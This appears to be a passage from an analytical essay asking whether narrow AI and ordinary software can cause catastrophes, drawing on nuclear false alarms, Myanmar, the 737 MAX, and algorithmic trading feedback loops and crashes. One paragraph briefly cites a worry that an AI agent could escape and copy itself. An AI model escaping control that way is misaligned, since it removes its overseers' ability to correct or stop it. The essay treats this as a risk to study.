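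The 1980 chip illustrates the argument from authority. It was connected to a display, and it got some bomber crews out of bed. If the same chip had been connected directly to the missiles, it could have started a nuclear war without being any more intelligent. No one built a system quite like that, but the Soviet Union came closer in the 1980s with one called Perimeter. If bombs were going off and nobody could reach the country's leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles.

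### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

A system can also do harm through scale, even if it has very little power over any one person. Facebook's software ranks posts for each user, largely by predicting which ones the user will react to. It can learn that frightening or hateful posts get reactions without understanding them. By the mid-2010s, most users in Myanmar used little of the internet besides Facebook, so one ranking rule shaped much of what they read.

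In August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A year later, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. It considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide. The mission said that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. It did not determine how much of the violence Facebook posts had caused, and recommended that this be examined independently.

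The role of Facebook's algorithms in the atrocities against the Rohingya is still disputed. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the group, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, had therefore contributed to the atrocities and not merely hosted other people's words. But soldiers carried out the campaign under orders, and the military ran covert propaganda pages that would have found readers under any ranking rule. Anti-Rohingya violence also predates mass use of Facebook. In 2012, when only about 1% of people in Myanmar were online, clashes in Rakhine State killed about 200 people and drove more than 100,000 from their homes.

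The ranking software very likely gave hateful posts a larger audience. Nobody knows how many deaths resulted, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2017 if posts had appeared in order of date.

The remaining route is misuse, in which a hostile person or group uses a narrow scientific design tool to help develop a weapon.

### The 737 MAX and ordinary software

If authority matters more than generality, software that nobody would call intelligent should also have killed people, and it has. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas lists decades of such failures in *On AI Ethics and Regulation*. The deadliest involved MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX that was a chief cause of two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019.

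MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor was wrong, so the program kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Aircraft engineers call how far a program may move a control surface its "authority". During development, Boeing had raised the authority of MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of tail movement at a time. With the lower limit, the pilots could have handled the same faulty reading much more easily.

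The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States, also on Arkoudas's list, shows why connections matter. A bug silenced an alarm system in a control room. The alarms could not switch anything on or off, but the operators relied on them and did not realise without them that power lines were failing. The blackout affected 50 million people and contributed to nearly 100 deaths.

Arkoudas concludes from this record, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, that the damage from conventional software errors "dwarfs" any damage from AI. That was probably true when he wrote it, in about 2024. But ordinary software has been around for longer and runs far more of the world's machinery, so it would have done more total damage even if AI were more dangerous per use. The comparison also depends on what counts as AI. Arkoudas treats the Soviet warning system that gave a false alarm in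 1983 as ordinary software, while Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list that alarm as an AI failure.

Arkoudas thinks fears of extinction from AI are unfounded, and uses his list to argue against special regulation of the technology. The list supports Marcus at least as well, since it consists of unintelligent programs that did serious harm because of what people had connected them to. Still, the highest death toll on the list is 346, from two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash, and its MCAS software had no way to prevent this.

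### How limited disruptions could add up

Although each of these disasters was small, many of them together might gradually weaken institutions until a catastrophe occurs. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk and describes it in four stages. First, a small disturbance occurs, such as a bug in one model. Second, it spreads to connected systems that build on the faulty output. Third, the effects reinforce one another. Finally, at some threshold, the whole network changes state abruptly. An illustrative scenario set in 2040 combines AI-made propaganda, attacks on household devices and power grids, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but together they leave society with little capacity to recover.

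The argument depends on people not fully restoring a society's capacity to absorb shocks between disruptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Each disruption removes 5 units of that capacity, and people restore 4 before the next one arrives. At the start, the society could survive a shock of 30 units. After 80 disruptions, its capacity is down to 20, and the same shock causes a collapse. If people restored all 5 units each time, the capacity would return to 100 and the number of disruptions would not matter.

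The argument therefore depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Kasirzadeh does not estimate either rate, and leaves it to other work to find the thresholds. The cases above suggest that repair can sometimes outpace damage. After the false alarms, NORAD built a separate site for testing software, changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, and had Strategic Air Command check NORAD's data against the sensors before alerting the bombers. But those failures had an obvious cause and one organization responsible for fixing them. The accumulative argument is much harder to dismiss for a slow loss of trust in elections or news, where both are missing.

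The 2040 scenario is also weak evidence about narrow AI, because it includes many AI assistants and agents that adapt to the people they deal with.

### The reply that people supplied the generality

Defenders of the generality argument can give the same reply to all these cases as they gave about the protein-design model, that people supplied whatever the machine lacked. Soldiers and propagandists did the planning in Myanmar. Engineers decided what MCAS could move, and governments built the warheads and wrote the plans for using them. On this account, narrow AI is a component of human projects, and the general intelligence that makes those projects dangerous is human.

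The false alarms even give the reply some extra support, because the general intelligence of the people on duty prevented the harm. They knew what a real attack should look like and could compare the warning with evidence and experience that the program did not have.

This reply is a fair description, but it weakens the claim that narrow AI cannot cause a catastrophe to the claim that it cannot do so without people, who are always involved. The reply is also weakest for nuclear weapons, where the authority argument is strongest. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that because nuclear weapons must be ready to launch at once, people have made almost all the decisions in advance. The human contribution to an accidental war could be a plan written years earlier by officers who only wanted to deter an attack. The plan would reflect their intelligence, but they would not be there to notice that the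 reported missiles were sunlight reflecting off clouds.

### A test for whether the system caused the harm

Both sides can describe the same event in their own terms, so a test that does not depend on the description would help. One possible test is whether the harm would still have occurred if a simpler tool or human judgement had replaced the system. Arkoudas asks a similar question, "Compared to what?", about claims that algorithms are biased, since the usual alternative to an algorithm is a person, who also has biases.

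The 737 MAX is the clearest case. A warning light connected to the same faulty sensor would have alarmed the pilots but could not have pushed the nose down, and pilots flying by hand would have had no reason to dive, so the program caused those crashes. In the 2003 blackout, an older, cruder alarm that worked would probably have let the operators limit the damage, although the first power lines would still have failed.

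Myanmar's army could have carried out its campaign without a ranking algorithm, just as radio stations in Rwanda incited genocide in 1994 without one. But some of the violence by civilians in Myanmar might not have happened under a different ranking rule, so the software could have caused part of the harm. When a hostile user does harm with a design tool, whether the tool caused that harm depends on whether the user could have managed without it.

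The NORAD equipment plainly caused the alerts of 1979 and 1980, because officers looking only at the satellites and radars saw no attack. But human observers with simpler equipment would have made other mistakes. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack.

The test does not settle whether generality matters, because MCAS passes it without any generality and people still decided what MCAS could control. The test also fails when causes accumulate. In the toy calculation, removing any one of the 80 disruptions would leave a capacity of 21, and the shock of 30 would still bring collapse. No single disruption would count as a cause, even though together they caused the collapse. For accumulative risk, the comparison must therefore be with a world that has none of the AI disruptions.

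## The case that automated trading is the exception

If authority and connections matter more than generality, trading programs should be among the most dangerous narrow systems in use. A live trading program sends orders itself, and a trade usually takes place before anyone at the firm has looked at it. People set the program's limits beforehand and can stop it with a kill switch, but they do not approve each trade. This is the normal way to trade. Goehmann (2025) reports that algorithms drive the vast majority of trades, and Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, puts the share as high as 75 per cent in some markets.

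Trading programs differ from a thermostat, which also acts without approval, because they combine three features. They react faster than people can, many of them respond to the same signals, and the markets they trade in are linked. A fall in the price of index futures, which are contracts on a basket of shares, reaches the shares within moments because other programs trade on any gap between the two prices. Share prices affect the rest of the economy through pension funds, company finances and loans secured on shares.

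### How much people claim

The best-known writers on AI risk use trading mostly as an illustration. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) draws three lessons from the flash crash of 2010. Simple components can interact in complicated and unexpected ways, so risk may build up without anyone noticing. A program can do great damage by following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. Automation also helped to end the crash as well as to cause it, because an automatic pause in trading worked faster than a person could have. But Bostrom calls the story a digression, because he thinks the threat from such programs differs fundamentally from the threat of superintelligence.

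*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the crash as an analogy for a "flash war", in which automated defence systems respond to a false alarm with attacks and counter-attacks before anyone can step in. It notes that the market recovered quickly, but the victims of a flash war might not. The analogy works for the speed of events but not for their aftermath. Traders can profit by buying a share that has become far too cheap, and their buying pushes the price back up, but there is no similar profit in repairing the damage from a missile strike.

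George Dvorsky argued in Gizmodo's 2013 article *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* that a disaster caused by narrow AI would be containable, but "just barely". He worried less about the power of such systems than about how fast they could do damage, and his main example was high-frequency trading. He conceded that flash crashes might never cause an economic disaster, but he thought it reasonable to fear massive and irrecoverable losses if trading grew in speed and scope without better safeguards.

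In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make financial crises faster and more severe. By a crisis they mean the kind that costs large economies trillions of dollars. They expect AI to amplify the existing causes of crises rather than create new ones. Those causes are heavy borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and a system so opaque that firms stop trusting each other.

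High-frequency trading is not their main concern, however. *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a set of lecture slides, lists "a runaway algorithm" among the non-systemic problems, along with scams and bias. The slides treat AI in bank treasuries, the departments that manage a bank's cash, as a systemic vulnerability. In a panic, that software may decide whether the bank withdraws its money from everyone else. So the most developed version of the argument makes a stronger case for finance as an exception than for trading.

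These writers' claims cast doubt on the generality argument because they imply that narrow programs can together cause harm well beyond the task that any of them performs. None of the writers claims that a market crash could end civilisation by itself.

### How a small fall becomes a large one

The basic mechanism is a feedback loop, and a simple formula describes it. Suppose that every 1 per cent fall in the price triggers enough selling to lower the price by a further g per cent. An initial shock of S then causes a second fall of g × S, which causes a third of g² × S, and so on. If g is below 1, each fall is smaller than the last and the total is

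S + gS + g²S + g³S + … = S / (1 − g)

The table gives the results for a 2 per cent shock. The shock counts as the first step, and every fall is measured against the starting price.

| g | Total fall after 5 steps | Total fall after 10 steps | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | No floor |

When g is 1, every step repeats the full 2 per cent, and the price would reach zero after 50 steps unless something changed.

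The final fall grows faster as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the fall from 4 to 5 per cent, but raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 10 to 20 per cent. The size of the shock, S, matters less, since doubling it only doubles the fall. Brunnermeier and Landau (2026), in *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction*, make a similar point about governments, that the impact of a crisis depends less on the first disturbance than on the response to it. Hall, in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, calls "the forces of amplification" the committee's enemy.

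The formula does not include time. Ten steps produce the same fall whether each takes a day or a tenth of a second, and Wall Street crashed in 1929 without computers. Speed matters because it can prevent investors from slowing the fall. Those who think a share has become too cheap will buy it, which lowers g, but they need at least a few minutes to notice the fall, check that nothing is wrong with the company and decide. If each step takes a tenth of a second, the table's ten steps are over in one second.

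There is some evidence that programs already move prices faster than people can respond. Wellman (2016) cites a 2013 study that counted 18,520 extreme price moves at such speeds in five years. That is about 15 every trading day, so nearly all of them must have been harmless. The study attributed them to programs reacting to one another. Wellman also gives a rival explanation, a special type of order that can override the usual routing to the best price on any exchange. A large order of that kind could use up the bids on one exchange, much like the 1,500-share sale in the earlier example, without any feedback between programs.

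### Why g rises during a crash

The value of g is not fixed. It is a ratio of two quantities:

g = shares that a 1 per cent fall causes people and programs to sell ÷ shares that it takes to push the price down 1 per cent

Suppose that each 1 per cent fall triggers sales of 10,000 shares, and that the order book has enough bids that 20,000 shares must be sold to lower the price by 1 per cent. Then g is 0.5. When market makers start to cancel their bids, g rises even though the sellers behave as before. If three-eighths of the bids disappear, selling 12,500 shares is enough to lower the price by 1 per cent, and g is 0.8. If half of them disappear, g is 1.

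This can happen partway through a crash. With g at 0.5, a shock of 2 per cent leads to a second fall of 1 per cent, for a total of 3. If the market makers then withdraw three-eighths of the bids, the next falls are 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, adding another 4 per cent. The market ends up 7 per cent down, instead of the 4 per cent it would have lost if the bids had stayed. If they withdraw half the bids, the market keeps falling by 1 per cent at every step indefinitely.

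The top half of the ratio can rise as well, as margin calls reach investors who had borrowed less.

Buyers with a longer view have the opposite effect. In a column on the same subject, Danielsson and Uthemann note that prices which fall below their fundamental value in a crisis often recover quickly, so buying can be profitable. Once enough of these buyers arrive, it takes many more shares to push the price down, and g drops. A market might therefore have a g of 1 for only a few minutes, but this doesn't establish how much damage it can do in that time.

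### Programs that work alone and fail together

Every program in this example could be working properly. The sellers sell when their instructions require it, and the market makers protect themselves from losses. A market can therefore fail even when every program in it does what it was designed to do. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X doesn't cover this kind of failure, so it limits the damage less than it seemed to.

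Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, give a simpler example from outside finance. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably so as to be the cheapest. The other program charged 1.270589 times the cheapest price. That seller may not have owned a copy, and could have planned to buy the cheap one and resell it at a profit of 27 per cent. Each day, the two rules together multiplied the price by

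0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266

At that rate a $20 book passes $20 million in about two months. The actual price reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed.

Neither rule is dangerous alone, and an inspector who looked at only one of the programs would find nothing wrong with it. The first rule only undercuts a competitor by a third of a per cent, and shops add mark-ups like the second every day. Together they make the price grow exponentially because the product of the two numbers is above 1, as it would be with any mark-up over about 0.37 per cent.

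The booksellers did little harm, because nobody had to buy the book and the programs changed their prices only once a day. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the programs had changed prices ten times a second, the price of a $20 book would have passed $2 million within five seconds and the annual output of the United States within twelve. They doubt that a person watching such a system could do much about it. They think even the 36 minutes of the 2010 crash were probably too short for a large company to approve a response involving so much money.

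They see trading as one case among many, and expect similar accidents with self-driving cars and electricity grids. For example, if several power companies each found that 2 a.m. was the cheapest time to charge their customers' cars, they might all start charging at once and overload the grid. If they are right, trading is less an exception than the first field where many programs interacted at high speed.

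Chiodo and Müller also argue that the risk grows with the number of pairs of programs that might interact. N programs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 programs form 190 pairs and 200 form 19,900. The number of pairs seems a poor measure of risk on an exchange, where programs affect each other mainly through the price and the order book. A market where 100 programs buy while another 100 sell may be steadier than one where 20 programs all sell together.

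### Shared models

Whether programs sell together depends partly on what they have in common. Gary Gensler, then head of the US securities regulator, warned in *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that many firms might make similar decisions because they got the same signal from one AI model or data supplier. He predicted that AI might be central to the official accounts of a future financial crisis, and said that rules requiring each firm to manage its own models would not be enough.

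Funds that use the same trading model can all sell at once, even if each one rarely sells. Suppose 100 funds of equal size each have a 10 per cent chance of selling after a certain kind of bad news. If their models are unrelated, about 10 funds will sell, give or take 3, and the number selling will practically never reach 50. If they all use the same model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 will sell and a 90 per cent chance that none will. The average amount of selling and the behaviour of each fund are the same in both cases, so a regulator who checked the funds one at a time could not tell the two markets apart.

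According to Frazier, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that reliance on a few models could lead to spirals of selling. But Cowen expects the number of models to grow and firms with original ones to do better for their clients, so he thinks more AI should make a crash less likely. One reason to doubt this, given in Danielsson's slides, is that only a handful of companies can afford to build the leading models, and the freely downloadable alternatives were trained on much the same data.

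For trading programs, Cowen may have the better case. Gensler gave no figures for how many trading firms rely on the same model, and a high-frequency firm has a strong incentive to keep its methods secret and different from its rivals'. But programs built on different models will still sell at the same time if they all have a rule to sell when prices fall.

### The advantage of selling first

Danielsson and Uthemann give a more formal argument that speed makes a market fragile. In their model, investors face a shock and must either stay or "run" by selling or withdrawing their money. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses. An investor who stays pays c, and receives b only if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is greater than the system's resilience, θ. If θ is 0.4, for instance, a crisis occurs when more than 40 per cent of investors run.

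An investor who has no idea what the others will do considers every share of runners from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of no crisis is then θ, so staying is worth θ × b − c on average, which is positive only if θ is above c/b. Below this threshold, running is rational for everyone, even though they would all have been better off if everyone had stayed.

Danielsson and Uthemann then let some of the investors be AI systems. A human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, because the price may have dropped before the order gets through, while an AI always succeeds. If AI systems make up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes

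θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when all the investors are human, 0.40 when half are AI and 0.50 when all are AI. It rises because staying is riskier when more of the other investors can get out in time. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would withstand the shock if all the investors were human but suffer a run if half were AI, with no change in the health of any bank or company.

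The result depends heavily on p. If people could also always get out in time, p would be 1, the threshold would be c/b whatever the share of AI, and speed would make no difference. In the model, AI systems are also better informed than people. This does not change the threshold, but fewer investors run when they have no need to, and when there is a run, it is closer to complete.

The same systems could also prevent a crisis. An AI that did not judge its own firm's survival to be at risk might treat low prices as a chance to buy, and if most of them did so, their buying would absorb the shock. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and the rare bad ones worse. That is plausible, but it comes from reasoning about incentives and would be very hard to check against data, because a long calm period is consistent with their prediction.

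They think that if a run did start, stress that once took days or weeks to develop could develop in minutes or hours. In past crises, central bankers could telephone the heads of large banks and press them not to sell, but an AI might sell everything before a banker picked up the phone.

### Whether trading programs are AI

One objection is that most of these trading programs are not AI. Many only follow rules that somebody wrote, so a market crash they cause may teach us about software but not about AI. Bostrom himself says that the programs in the 2010 crash were not particularly intelligent or sophisticated. Danielsson and Uthemann treat algorithmic trading as an earlier technology that sometimes destabilised markets, much as the telegraph did. They reserve "AI" for systems that work out how to maximise some goal, which would include a reinforcement-learning trader but not a program that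 sells 1,000 shares a minute.

Others use the label more freely. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the 2010 crash as *Incident 28*. The OECD's *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street*, an entry in a similar catalogue, applies the label to the 1987 crash as well. The host of the blog Naked Capitalism, in a preface to the column by Danielsson and Uthemann, agrees about 1987 and concludes that the world has already had a major AI financial crisis.

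The two catalogue entries are weak evidence. The first gives the wrong date for the crash and identifies the technology only tentatively, as a form of statistical prediction if software was setting the prices automatically. An AI system wrote the reasons for the second entry's classification, and the page carries a notice that it should not be taken as the OECD's official view. Neither entry is based on an examination of the trading firms' code.

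Bostrom's own answer is probably the most useful. He thinks no sharp line separates AI from other software, and that whether a system's abilities are narrow or general matters more. Older kinds of trading programs are narrow, whether or not people call them AI.

The AI label makes no difference to the feedback loop, because a program that sells 10,000 shares after a 1 per cent fall adds the same amount to g whether a programmer wrote that rule or the program learned it from data. The label also matters little in EU law, which counts even the simplest of these programs as algorithmic trading. The objection may even backfire as a reply to the generality argument, because if programs too crude to count as AI can throw a whole market into disorder, then disorder on that scale does not require generality.

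Whether a trading program counts as AI does matter for predicting its behavior. A programmer can read a fixed rule and say in advance what it will do when prices fall, but has to test a learned rule to find out, and that rule may change as the program keeps learning. The 2010 crash is therefore better evidence of how markets amplify selling than of how more advanced AI would behave in a market.

Whether trading programs count as AI also matters for the safety record. If they don't, the crashes of 1987 and 2010 would not be AI failures, but the 39 years without a catastrophe since 1987 would not be evidence about narrow AI either, because the programs running during most of that time would not have been AI.

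## The case that trading failures are contained like other industrial accidents

Someone can accept that programs can amplify a fall in prices and still deny that trading is an exception. On this view, a trading failure is like a boiler explosion or a train crash. Everyone notices it, the company responsible loses a lot of money, and engineers and regulators then make changes so that it is less likely to happen again. Trading failures have been common for decades, and none has spread beyond finance.

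The frequency of trading failures supports this argument, because people learn quickly from failures that are common and survivable. Flying became safe this way, but nobody could learn from a series of nuclear wars. A trading failure also tends to hurt the program's owner first. A program that sells shares too cheaply loses its firm's money on every trade, so the firm has good reason to test it beforehand and stop it quickly. The buyers gain what the firm loses, and the companies whose shares were sold carry on as before.

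This is also a reasonable answer to the point that the largest past loss is a poor guide to the next one. That point assumed that new failures come from the same distribution as the old ones. Later failures come from a safer distribution, but only to the extent that repairs remove the causes of earlier ones.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest general version of the containment argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

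Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capability to keep growing, and want people to focus on stopping capable systems from gaining too much power. This is close to Marcus's view that a machine is dangerous if people empower it enough, but they draw the hopeful conclusion that people, who choose what a system may control, can choose carefully. Their argument depends little on whether a system is narrow. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, which summarises part of their book *AI Snake Oil*, they see generality as a ladder that computing has climbed gradually, with no sharp line between general AI and the rest.

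"AI as Normal Technology" proposes few safeguards that require a person to approve each action. It argues that this person would end up approving actions without checking them, or that less careful competitors would win by doing without one. Its preferred safeguards are audits before and during use, live monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and devices that stop it automatically at preset thresholds. For tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, it argues that engineers are good at building narrow tools for the fast part while people control the overall system. A trading program with preset limits and a kill switch fits that description well.

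Narayanan and Kapoor hold the companies that build and deploy AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, and regulation to fill the gaps. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers bore the cost. This ended when regulators made the companies bear it. In their modern example, self-driving cars, Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe the companies' safety records helped cause these results, although the sample is small, with Tesla as the only other company.

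They say very little about finance. They mention the flash crash of 2010, in which people thought high-frequency trading had played a part, and the new curbs that followed, including circuit breakers. They use it as an example of how regulators can act when automation reaches an important new area, but they do not examine whether the curbs worked.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the essay's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. That objection matters for the essay's view of advanced AI, but an execution algorithm needs neither skill, so the argument that trading failures are contained can still hold.

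### Who pays and who gets the blame

Incentives work only if people can tell who caused the harm, a point Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make by comparing transport with social media. People can usually trace the fault in a self-driving car crash, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute whether ranking algorithms have harmed society, and neither market forces nor regulators have done much about the alleged harms.

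Trading seems to belong in both categories. If one firm's faulty program floods an exchange with orders, the records show whose orders they were, and the firm has probably lost money already. If prices collapse because 100 working programs all sell, there may be no culprit, and each firm bears only a small part of the damage, so no single firm has much commercial reason to prevent it. The containment argument is therefore much stronger for malfunctions than for the joint failures that worry Danielsson and Uthemann.

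Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why their optimism about accidents might be wrong. Competition might be so intense that the usual remedies fail. A company might be so large that it takes civilisation down with it when it goes bankrupt. Or an AI agent run by an obscure company might escape and copy itself. Escape is not a serious worry with a fixed-rule trading program. The concern about size does apply to trading, but more to a large bank than to a high-frequency firm, since most high-frequency firms could disappear without much effect on anyone's wages or mortgage. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a flaw in one model can affect every application that relies on it, which is close to Gensler's concern about shared signals.

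People who make this case expect accidents to do most of their damage locally, so a country that regulates badly will mostly harm itself and has a reason to regulate better. I think this argument fits reactors and cars better than markets, because markets are linked across borders.

In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which is mainly about misuse. They argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, over restrictions based on harms that have not happened yet. But they concede that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. This is a problem for anyone who relies on existing institutions to contain failures,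 because it suggests that those institutions could do so but often don't.

### What automated quoting did to liquidity

Defenders of the containment view can also argue that trading programs make markets more liquid. If they do, it takes more selling to move the price, and g, the strength of the feedback loop, is lower.

Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew in the early 2000s, but that alone does not show which caused the other. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to separate them. Until 2003, clerks there typed in the best bid and ask for each stock by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed, which gave trading programs much faster information. It switched six large stocks on 29 January 2003, over 200 more during the next two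 months, and the rest by 27 May. This gradual rollout let the researchers compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not, on the same day. Anything that affected the whole market, such as that spring's rise in share prices, affected both groups and dropped out of the comparison.

The 2008 version of the paper covers 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. The researchers could not see which orders came from programs, so they estimated automated trading from the number of electronic messages, such as orders and cancellations, relative to the value traded. Message traffic rose by about 50 per cent in the most active fifth of stocks. In the fifth with the largest companies, the quoted half-spread (half the gap between bid and ask prices) fell by 0.50 basis points, or 0.005 per cent of the share price. This drop was about a tenth of its average level, and a little under a quarter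 of a cent on a typical $45.90 share. The effective half-spread, based on actual trade prices, fell by 0.17 basis points.

Using the switch to estimate the effect of algorithmic trading itself, the researchers found clear improvements only in the largest two-fifths of companies. Most small stocks switched on the last day, which left little to compare them with. The number of shares on offer at the best prices fell, but not by enough to cancel the gain for a typical large order.

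They had expected market makers to earn less, because programs would bring more competition. Market makers earned more. The effective half-spread is the sum of what a market maker keeps and what it loses when the price moves against it after a trade. For the largest companies, the researchers' conference slides give the effect of one unit more algorithmic trading, in basis points, as

−0.18 = +0.35 − 0.53

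Customers paid 0.18 less and market makers kept 0.35 more, because losses to better-informed traders fell by 0.53. A program can withdraw an outdated quote before someone exploits it. The researchers suspect that few firms had good algorithms in 2003, so those that did could keep part of the gain.

Later evidence on speed is less favourable. *Ultra-Fast Activity and Intraday Market Quality* (2018) found that more ultra-fast machine activity went with wider spreads and fewer shares on offer within the day, even after allowing for volatility. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) studied periods when bad weather disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York, and found that liquidity improved and volatility fell when the fastest traders lost their head start. These results can be consistent with the earlier evidence, because automatic quotes gave everyone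 fresher information, while a private microwave link gives only a few firms an advantage.

The 2008 paper also reports that algorithmic trading grew from almost nothing to about a third of US trading volume in roughly ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. They compared AI with electric power, which took nearly 40 years to measurably raise productivity. If trading programs count as AI, trading is a fairly good counterexample to their claim.

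### Who buys when prices lurch

Liquidity during a sharp fall matters more to this dispute than liquidity on an ordinary day. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) tests whether high-frequency traders supply or drain liquidity at such moments.

The study used NASDAQ trading data from 2008 and 2009 in which the exchange had identified 26 high-frequency firms. It divided trading in the 40 largest stocks into 45.2 million ten-second intervals, removed the part of each price change that its model could predict, and classed the most extreme 0.1 per cent of what remained as extreme price movements. The average price change in these 45,200 movements was 0.48 per cent, about 17 times the usual change. For each movement, the study counted the shares that high-frequency traders bought or sold in the direction of the move, which pushes the price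 further, and the shares they traded against it, which dampens the move.

On average, the high-frequency traders took 2,296 shares in the direction of the price move and supplied 2,539 against it, a net supply of 243. Their net supply was higher in the largest quarter of moves (546 shares) than in the smallest (116). They also didn't seem to set off the moves, since they traded slightly in the opposite direction in the ten seconds beforehand.

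However, high-frequency traders sometimes did the opposite of their average behavior. The table shows the net number of shares per stock they supplied or took, grouped by how many of the 40 stocks had an extreme move in the same ten seconds.

| Stocks moving at once | Number of extreme moves | Net shares per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | 1,296 supplied |
| 2 | 7,326 | 55 supplied (statistically no different from zero) |
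| 3 | 4,353 | 389 taken |
| 10 | 690 | 796 taken |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | 1,684 taken |

Moves that involved two or more stocks made up 57 per cent of the total, and in those the high-frequency traders took 549 shares per stock on average. The overall figure is positive only because they supplied so much when a stock moved alone:

0.43 × 1,296 − 0.57 × 549 ≈ 243

High-frequency traders probably stop cushioning prices when many stocks have extreme moves at once because of the risk. A firm that buys one falling stock can absorb the loss if the price keeps falling, but a firm that buys ten at once may reach its limits. A rough measure of what these traders stood to lose in the next ten seconds rose from $287 when no stock had an extreme move to $936 when one did, and to more than $5,000 when more than ten did. They also stopped cushioning prices when extreme moves in the same direction kept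 recurring during the day, usually after the fourth.

So these traders seem to lower g when one share falls and raise it when many fall together. But the version in Sokolov's thesis adds that even in joint moves, they took fewer shares than their usual behaviour would predict for price changes of that size.

The evidence has limits in both directions. NASDAQ handled only 30 to 40 per cent of trading in these stocks, and the data combine all 26 firms, so some may have kept buying while others withdrew. Two-thirds of the moves came between September and November 2008, the worst months of the financial crisis. On the other hand, the "extreme" moves happened about twice a day in each stock. A market-wide crash is far outside that range, and the table gives little reason to expect the buyers to return as more stocks move together.

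### What would settle the disagreement

Benefits on an average day say little about rare joint failures. Suppose a serious one occurs about once in ten years, or 2,500 trading days. The chance that the 167 days of the New York study would include one is

1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^167 ≈ 6.5 per cent

The study's figures could all be correct and still provide no evidence about the turbulent days that matter most here. Another decade of narrow spreads would add little evidence that trading failures are contained, because Danielsson and Uthemann also expect markets to be calm most of the time.

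More useful evidence would come from repeating the study of extreme moves with recent data that covers all exchanges and futures and separates each firm's trades. Brogaard's group wanted to know whether high-frequency trading had changed since the late 2000s. If the containment view is right, then after each round of new rules, firms should keep more bids in place when stocks fall together, and other buyers should arrive sooner. If firms still withdraw more when more stocks are involved, people have learned to prevent malfunctions but have not made joint failures any safer.

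It would also help to know who bore the losses from each failure. If the firm at fault bore most of them, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of incentives. If other investors did, that would suggest that trading has the same problem as steamboats before regulation. The strongest evidence would come from outside the market, in the weeks after a severe joint fall. If trading programs had caused banks to cut lending or payments to fail, the containment view would be seriously weakened. If lending and payments were unaffected, that would be much better evidence for containment than any number of quiet years.

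## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of trading programs failing together lasted about half an hour on the afternoon of Thursday, 6 May 2010. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities.

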